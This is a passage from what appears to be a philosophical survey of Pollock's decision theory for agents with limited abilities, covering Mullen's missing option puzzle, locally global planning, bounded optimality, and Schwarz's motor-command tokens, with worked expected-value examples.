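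Brenda should surely go home. But if the options are decisions, as Hedden proposes, deciding to cross has an expected value of 10, because the average covers only cases in which Black leaves her alone. Mullen calls this the missing option puzzle. Some option must correspond to crossing the creek, but the obvious candidates leave out the danger. He denies that the case is too far-fetched to matter, since Brenda only has to believe that something, such as a fear of water, might stop her from deciding.

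Pollock's policies seem to handle Brenda's case well. Mullen assumes that if Brenda performs no action, it is because Black has struck her down. "Try to cross if you can" is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (–50) = –20, and going home is worth 0.

Mullen's counterexample involves another hiker named Jane at the same creek. Hedden's Jane can decide to cross but doubts that she would reach the other side, whereas Mullen's Jane doubts that she can decide. She gives herself a 0.5 chance of being able to decide to cross and a 0.8 chance of being able to decide to go home, because Black might strike her down just before either decision.

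Under the policy for going home, Jane does nothing if she cannot try to go home. In some of the cases where she does nothing and could not have gone home, Black struck her down as she was about to decide to cross. So a danger of crossing affects the value of going home, and vice versa. Mullen concludes that Pollock has identified the wrong options.

This conclusion does not yet follow, because the terms Mullen objects to cancel. The value of doing nothing when Jane cannot try to go home appears both in the expected value of the policy and in the baseline that Pollock subtracts, so his expected utility depends only on cases in which she can try. If the wrong dangers still affect the result, they must do so through EV(nil/can-try-A), the value of doing nothing when she could have tried. Mullen does not calculate this value, which depends on how one interprets nil.

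Suppose first that doing nothing is evidence that Black has struck. If Jane could have crossed but did nothing, Black must have struck her down as she was about to decide to go home. If she could have gone home but did nothing, he must have struck as she was about to decide to cross. With Brenda's utilities, the baseline is –50 both times:

- Crossing scores 0.5 × (10 + 50) = 30.
- Going home scores 0.8 × (0 + 50) = 40.

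The calculation does include the wrong dangers, since it counts in each action's favor that it avoids a harm only the other would bring. But it still ranks the actions sensibly. If we instead count each action's own danger directly, crossing has a value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (–50) = –20 and going home has a value of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (–50) = –10. Going home comes out 10 higher in both calculations, because the harm is equally bad whichever decision causes it.

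If the harms differ, the ranking can go wrong. Suppose being struck down when about to go home is worth –80, while the other harm stays at –50. The direct calculation gives –20 for crossing and –16 for going home, so Jane should go home. Pollock's measure favours crossing, which scores 0.5 × (10 + 80) = 45, while going home still scores 40. The extra danger of going home raises the score of crossing too much. Mullen's objection therefore succeeds on this interpretation, though in Jane's case the advice is bad only if the harms are unequal.

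Treating nil as evidence also undermines the last step of Pollock's proof, which assumes that the baseline is the same for every action. Mullen describes a hiker named Cathy who is like Brenda but wants much more to continue. Suppose crossing is worth 80 to her, and there is a slight chance that she would stand on the bank and do nothing, which is worth 0. If she does nothing, Black has almost certainly struck her down, so EV(nil) is about –50. But if she could have crossed and did nothing, she is only standing on the bank, so the baseline for crossing is 0. Crossing therefore scores 0.5 × (80 – 0) = 40, and going home scores 0 + 50 = 50. As policies, however, crossing is worth 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × (–50) = 15, and going home is worth 0. Comparing the policies favors crossing, which is the better choice. Pollock's equivalence holds only if doing nothing is no evidence about what the agent could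 have tried, or if that evidence does not affect the value of nil.

The causal interpretation meets this need. Under this interpretation, we consider what would happen if the agent did nothing, holding fixed the probability that Black is waiting. Black strikes only someone who is about to decide, so a hiker who made no move toward either decision would be safe. If standing on the bank is worth 0, Jane's scores become 0.5 × 10 = 5 for crossing and 0.8 × 0 = 0 for going home. This removes the danger that should not count for Jane, but it also removes the danger that should count for Brenda. Her scores are 5 and 0 too, so Pollock's measure ranks crossing above going home, and it would do so even if being struck down were a thousand times worse.

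Mullen rejects another proposal for this fault. It treats Brenda as unsure which of two decision problems she faces, one with Black and one without, and averages the value of each option over both. Here too, crossing scores 5 and going home scores 0, because the calculation leaves out the harm of being struck down. Mullen does not criticize Pollock for this, but on the causal interpretation the criticism applies to Pollock as well, and it is more serious than the objection about Jane.

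The omission fits Pollock's view that the consequences of deciding to do something are irrelevant to whether one should do it. It matters little in the war game, because the opponent destroys the plane whether or not the player has chosen to use it. Pollock can also account for many losses during preparation by counting the preparation as part of trying. If a player sends a crew to the airstrip and loses both crew and plane, the attempt had arguably begun. But this does not work for Brenda, because Black strikes her before she begins anything. Pollock's measure is therefore unreliable when moving toward a choice triggers what prevents the attempt.

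### Options as counterfactuals

Mullen's own solution replaces the missing option with a counterfactual, a statement about what would happen if things were different. Brenda's option is the proposition that if she were able to decide to cross the creek, she would decide to cross it. This is true if she crosses, and also if Black strikes her down as she is about to decide, since she would have decided to cross had he not been there. It is false if she goes home. Its expected value therefore averages over the cases where she crosses and those where Black stops her from deciding to. Brenda should choose it only if she thinks being struck down is less than a fifth as likely as crossing.

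In Jane's case, the two counterfactuals assign each danger to the right option. The one about crossing is true when Black strikes as she is about to decide to cross, and the one about going home is true when he strikes as she is about to decide to go home. Mullen had considered the simpler option "Jane crosses or gets struck down", but that is true whenever Black strikes, whichever decision she was about to make.

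Mullen also argues that no new version of the puzzle can defeat his solution. If the option were an earlier mental event, such as willing to cross, one could imagine Black striking just before that event. A counterfactual is not an event in the process that leads to crossing, so Black cannot strike just before it.

The drawback is that Brenda cannot be certain of making the counterfactual true. If Black strikes her down, the counterfactual is true, but she has done nothing to make it true. Mullen accepts this, and objects that Pollock rules out a good solution by requiring an option the agent is certain she can carry out. He holds that someone who may be unable to carry out the best option in full should carry out as much of it as possible, which for Cathy means deciding to cross if she is able to. That is very close to Pollock's "try if you can", but Mullen scores the option by counting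 what happens to someone who would have decided to cross but was stopped, whereas Pollock counts what happens to someone who does nothing.

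## Choosing plans and building agents with limited abilities

Pollock's 2002 repair changes how an agent scores an action, but the agent still chooses actions one at a time. Pollock's *Plans And Decisions* (2005) argues that this is also a mistake, because agents must often choose actions in groups and so should compare plans. This objection does not depend on the earlier one, since it would hold even for an agent who never failed at anything. Pollock's *Against Optimality*, an undated paper that cites his work up to 2006, makes the same case to researchers who build planning software for robots.

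### Choosing actions together

Suppose an agent has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver in a one-ton truck. Both loads would fit, but carrying them together might damage the springs. The agent is considering whether to take the gold, the silver, or both in one trip. Pollock gives no numbers, so suppose each load is worth 10 on arrival, each trip subtracts 1, and the risk to the springs subtracts 5 on average. Taking either metal alone is then worth 9, and taking both together is worth 20 – 1 – 5 = 14. Under the optimality prescription, the agent should overload the truck. But if there is time for two trips, it could take the gold and then the silver, for a total of 18. Taking the gold alone is right only because it is part of a plan to make two trips.

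Choices can also interfere with one another, so two choices that are each best on their own can make a poor combination. Suppose a delivery robot with a low battery has to decide whether to recharge before or after delivering a package, and where to recharge. Considered separately, recharging first may look best because the battery is low, and a station far from the package's destination may look best because it is cheap. But if the robot also has work near that station that would keep it there all afternoon, it should either deliver the package first or pay more to recharge somewhere closer to the destination.

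A defender of expected value can accept both examples by adding "make two trips" to the list of options. Savage's definition of an act allows this, because a whole plan can have a consequence in each state of the world just as a single action can. Pollock expected planning researchers to respond, "Of course. So what?" He answers that adding plans to the list means giving up the idea of judging each action on its own merits. That seems fair, but the examples show only that agents should rank plans, not that ranking them by expected value is wrong.

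### Why there is no best plan

Decision-theoretic planning software of the period looked for a plan with the highest expected value, an approach Pollock calls "simple plan-based decision theory". An agent has to choose between two plans only if they compete, which he takes to mean that the merged plan has a lower expected value than at least one of them has alone. For example, an office robot has to copy a document and take it to either of two offices. Visiting both would take extra effort and gain nothing, so the plans compete. The natural rule is that an agent may adopt a plan if and only if no competing plan has a higher expected value.

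Pollock argues that almost every plan has a better competitor. Suppose delivering a copy adds 10 to a plan's utility, the trip to office 1 subtracts 2, the trip to office 2 subtracts 3, and recharging the battery adds 5.

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Deliver to office 1 | 10 – 2 = 8 |
| Deliver to office 2 | 10 – 3 = 7 |
| Deliver to office 2, then recharge | 7 + 5 = 12 |
| Deliver to office 1, then recharge | 8 + 5 = 13 |

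Office 1 is the better destination, but going to office 2 and then recharging is better than just going to office 1. The two plans still compete, because merging them would give 10 – 2 – 3 + 5 = 10, which is less than 12. Going to office 1 and then recharging is better still, until the robot adds another useful errand to the trip to office 2. Because a longer plan can almost always be found that is better, the rule would hardly ever make it rational to adopt any plan, which is absurd.

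One might reply that the robot should leave recharging out of the comparison because it has nothing to do with the document. Pollock answers that moving the gold and moving the silver are also unrelated goals, yet the agent had to combine them to find the better plan. A defender could instead compare only plans that serve the same goals, which would put office 1 ahead of office 2 and two truck trips ahead of one. But the agent would still have to decide which goals to plan for together, and that choice can change which plan is best. The delivery robot's best plan for recharging may not be part of its best plan for both recharging and delivering the package. Pollock makes a similar point about researchers who break planning into small, separate problems.

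A "universal plan" would cover the rest of the agent's existence. Nothing could be added to it, so universal plans could be ranked without later additions reversing the order. Savage considered the idea and rejected it because the world is too complex. Pollock illustrates the difficulty with an agent that can notice only 300 yes-or-no features of its situation. A universal plan for this agent would have to cover 2<sup>300</sup> possible situations, or about 10<sup>90</sup>, which is more than the number of elementary particles in the universe (about 10<sup>78</sup>, by the estimate he cites).

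Pollock shows that people manage without universal plans, using a puzzle about 300 numbered blocks on a table. Each block has a button. Pressing it costs $2 and makes a robot arm try to remove the block, and the player earns $100 if the arm succeeds. Each block has a 50% chance of being greasy. The arm always removes a clean block but has a 10% chance of removing a greasy one. The player has 300 turns, and between turns can pay $1 to see which blocks are left.

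The best plan is to press each button once and never look, and everyone Pollock asked found it quickly. The first press of a button succeeds 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55% of the time, for an average gain of $53. A block that stays on the table must be greasy, so pressing its button again gains only $8 on average. Yet a universal plan for this puzzle would have to cover about 10<sup>744</sup> states of knowledge, and Pollock found that no decision-theoretic planner of the time could solve the puzzle.

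### Locally global planning

Pollock concludes that an agent should stop looking for the best plan and keep improving the plans it has. He calls this locally global planning. The agent makes small "local" plans, such as a plan for getting gas, and judges them by their effect on its "master plan", which merges all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out. Thirty plans of ten steps each make a master plan with 300 instructions, whereas a universal plan would need at least 2<sup>300</sup>.

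If M is the master plan and P is a new local plan, then the marginal expected value of P is

MEV(P,M) = EV(M+P) – EV(M)

This counts how the old plans and the new one affect each other. Recharging a battery is worth little if the agent already plans to replace it soon, and a new plan that is valuable on its own may be a bad idea if it makes an old one unworkable.

A simple rule would be to adopt any plan whose marginal expected value is positive. But a robot truck that plans to fill up at one gas station and then finds a cheaper one should not plan to visit both. It should replace the old plan. Similarly, an agent that plans to carry the gold and silver together should drop that plan and add two others. Pollock therefore applies the rule to changes. A change C can delete several local plans and add several more, and MΔC is the master plan that results. Making the change is rational if and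 only if

EV(MΔC) > EV(M)

In the truck example, replacing the overloaded trip with two separate trips raises the value of the master plan from 14 to 18, so the agent should make the change. Replacing the overloaded trip with the gold trip alone would lower the value to 9, so the agent has to add both new plans at once.

An agent that follows this rule starts with an empty master plan. It picks a possible change, estimates its effect, makes the change if it helps, then looks for another. When the time comes to act, it uses the best plan it has found so far. This resembles Herbert Simon's satisficing, which means settling for a plan whose expected value reaches a set threshold, but Pollock's agent replaces a good plan whenever it finds a better one.

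Taken literally, the rule is very permissive. An office robot with no other plans may adopt the trip to office 2 even if it has already thought of the better trip to office 1, because either trip is better than nothing. Pollock does say that the better of two local plans is the one that adds more to the master plan, and the robot could still switch later. But the rule does not specify which changes the robot considers before it runs out of time, and how well it acts depends on those changes.

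Pollock agrees that a complete theory must explain how an agent finds changes worth considering. He tentatively suggests working backward from goals to the steps that would achieve them. The agent would assume that a new plan adds its full value to the master plan unless it has reason to expect interference. It would then look for interference and try to fix it, for example by reordering the steps. Pollock leaves open whether software could do this search efficiently.

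### The 2006 book and OSCAR

*Thinking about Acting* brings Pollock's two objections together. Chapter eight, which has the same title as the 2002 paper, covers action omnipotence and Pollock's expected utility. In chapter nine, he argues that agents should choose plans and then select actions because the chosen plans call for them. The next two chapters cover the expected utility of plans and locally global planning.

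Pollock had already worked out the connection in his 2003 paper. Someone who heats water for tea and then finds that she is out of tea has tried to make tea, even though she could not try the remaining steps. So an agent can try to carry out a simple sequence of steps if she can try the first. Adopting such a plan amounts to adopting a series of conditional policies: try the first step if you can, then try the second if you can and have tried the first, and so on.

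If the agent's actions are not evidence about background conditions, the plan's expected utility is the sum of the utilities its steps add, each multiplied by the probability that the agent gets far enough to try that step. Suppose heating the water has a utility of –1, tea has a utility of 10, and there is an 80% chance of finding a tea bag. If the agent is certain she can heat the water, the plan's expected utility is –1 + 0.8 × 10 = 7. In the 2003 paper, Pollock also states the rule for changing a master plan in terms of expected utility, whereas *Against Optimality* uses expected value.

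Pollock developed a software agent called OSCAR because he wanted to build agents that could reason and plan in the real world. In *Pollock on Practical Reasoning*, Hitchcock describes the design as it stood in 1995, when a rational agent was to adopt a plan only if its expected results were at least as good as those of any competing plan under consideration. Locally global planning drops this requirement.

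The part of OSCAR that Pollock implemented mainly worked out what to believe. It could draw provisional conclusions and withdraw them when it found reasons against them. Pollock reports that it could reason about perception, change, causes and probabilities in real time, with about 100,000 beliefs in its database. But he wrote that he was "not yet ready to implement" decision-theoretic planning, because the theory was incomplete. One of his summaries in *Publications* (2013), an online list of his work, describes the planning work as still underway. The case for locally global planning therefore rests on argument and examples, without results from a working planner.

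In *Against Optimality*, written in the 2000s about programs that searched for optimal plans, Pollock concluded that "all existing planners" would give logically incorrect solutions to the problems that a sophisticated robot faces in the real world. He also complained that the fastest planners needed complete information, so a program planning how to adopt a kitten would have to know about every kitten in the world. This complaint does not apply to the newer agents that Foster (2026) describes in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, which are built on large AI models and can make and revise plans without a complete model of their task. Limited computation is still a problem for them. Foster lists runaway resource use among their recurring failures, and argues that operating systems limit a program's resources without relating those resources to the value of its goal.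 Pollock's rule does not relate them either, since it compares master plans without counting the resources used to find them.

### The best program for a machine

The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), also start from the fact that thinking takes time, but they still seek an optimum. A chess program that always finds the right move is useless if it takes 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. They therefore look for the best program rather than the best action or plan. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program its hardware could run would do better in the same environment. The designer can do the optimizing in advance, so the agent does not have to work out how much thought each decision deserves.

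Pollock argues that there is no best plan because an agent can always extend a plan. Russell and Subramanian avoid this problem by looking for the best program for a given machine. They assume that the machine can run only a finite number of programs, so at least one must do as well as any other. Finding that program is hard, but they show how to do it for a simple class of machines, using an automated mail sorter as their example. Pollock had in mind something like a rover exploring an unfamiliar planet. The two approaches are compatible, since the best program for such a rover might use locally global planning, but Pollock does not show that it would.

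Morton makes a similar criticism in his review of *Thinking about Acting*. He takes Pollock to be asking how best to design agents with limited memory and computing power. Pollock's answer is to put a lot of effort into evaluating small plans and much less into the overall direction, but Morton finds no justification for dividing the effort this way. Pollock argues that small plans normally fit together, whereas Morton expects many exceptions and asks whether another compromise would give fewer bad results. Morton adds that even if each part of the method uses resources well, "a compound of maximally efficient procedures may not be maximally efficient".

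Morton also doubts that he could follow some of the procedures correctly. Even choosing a paperback at an airport seems to require comparing structured plans in the context of a plan for a large part of one's life. People make slips, and a routine that saves computation may be harder to follow. Morton therefore distinguishes between methods that would work if people followed them and methods that people would do well to try to follow. This distinction closely parallels Pollock's own point that the value of performing an action does not settle whether to try it, but applies it to decision methods.

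### Motor commands as options

Schwarz allows for limited abilities differently, by keeping the standard measure and changing the options. Suppose a robot can send its motors a command, L, that normally moves it left. A glass wall or a slippery floor might stop it, so "move left" should not be one of its options. Schwarz proposes that the robot's options be internal tokens, one for each command. The robot learns from experience how likely it is to move left when it chooses L\*, the token for L.

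Suppose this probability is 0.8 at first and falls to 0.5 when the robot gets new information about the floor. These numbers would fit a case with no wall, where a slippery floor halves the chance of moving. If the floor has a 40% chance of being slippery, the robot's chance of moving is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If the floor is certain to be slippery, the chance is 0.5. Suppose also that moving left is worth 10, failing to move is worth 0, and some other command guarantees a value of 6.

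| Option | Expected value at first | Expected value after the news |
|---|---|---|
| "Move left" | 10 | 10 |
| L\* | 8 | 5 |
| Other command | 6 | 6 |

The robot should choose L\* before the news and the other command after it. As in the bus strike example, the expected value of "move left" does not account for the chance of failure.

Jeffrey suggested that the option could be a gamble, such as moving left with probability 0.8 and staying in place with probability 0.2. Schwarz objects that this does not explain how the robot can tell which gamble a command offers, or how the gamble should depend on the floor. With tokens, the robot can choose L\*, see what happens, and adjust its probabilities. Schwarz notes that AI researchers already represent options roughly this way. He extends the idea to people by giving them tokens for the internal states that control their movements, attention and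 intentions.

Tokens also help with Jeffrey's example of an experienced marksman who adjusts his aim to suit the wind and his rifle. He can hold his joints in thousands of slightly different ways, and each is a separate choice that needs its own option. "Decide to shoot at the target" is too vague to tell them apart. "Decide to hold the joints in exactly this way" is precise enough, but the marksman does not know the physical details. If it were an option, he would count as irrational for failing to win a prize offered for choosing one exact configuration. Tokens distinguish the choices without describing them, so he can choose one without knowing what his joints are doing.

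Like Pollock, Schwarz counts failed attempts among the possible outcomes. His model can also cover many cases in which someone will be unable to try later. If a person decides today to make tea tomorrow, finding no tea bags is one possible outcome of the decision. A difficulty remains when something might stop an agent from choosing an option at all. Schwarz is inclined to limit decision theory to agents with full control over their decisions. He admits that this may exclude people who merely suspect that they lack it, such as someone who thinks a demon might strike her down just as she is about to decide to turn left. The expected value of deciding to turn left leaves out this danger, as in Brenda's case at the creek.

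Pollock's measure fills part of this gap because it includes the probability that the agent can try. Suppose the robot still has a 0.8 chance of moving left if it chooses L\*, but thinks there is a 0.3 chance that a fault will shut it down just as it is about to choose L\*. The expected value of L\* is still 8, so L\* beats the other command. If doing nothing is worth 0, Pollock's measure gives moving left a score of 0.7 × (8 – 0) = 5.6 and the other command a score of 6, so the robot should choose the other command. But if the shutdown also damaged the robot, then on the causal interpretation of doing nothing, the measure would leave out that damage, just as it leaves out the harm to Brenda.
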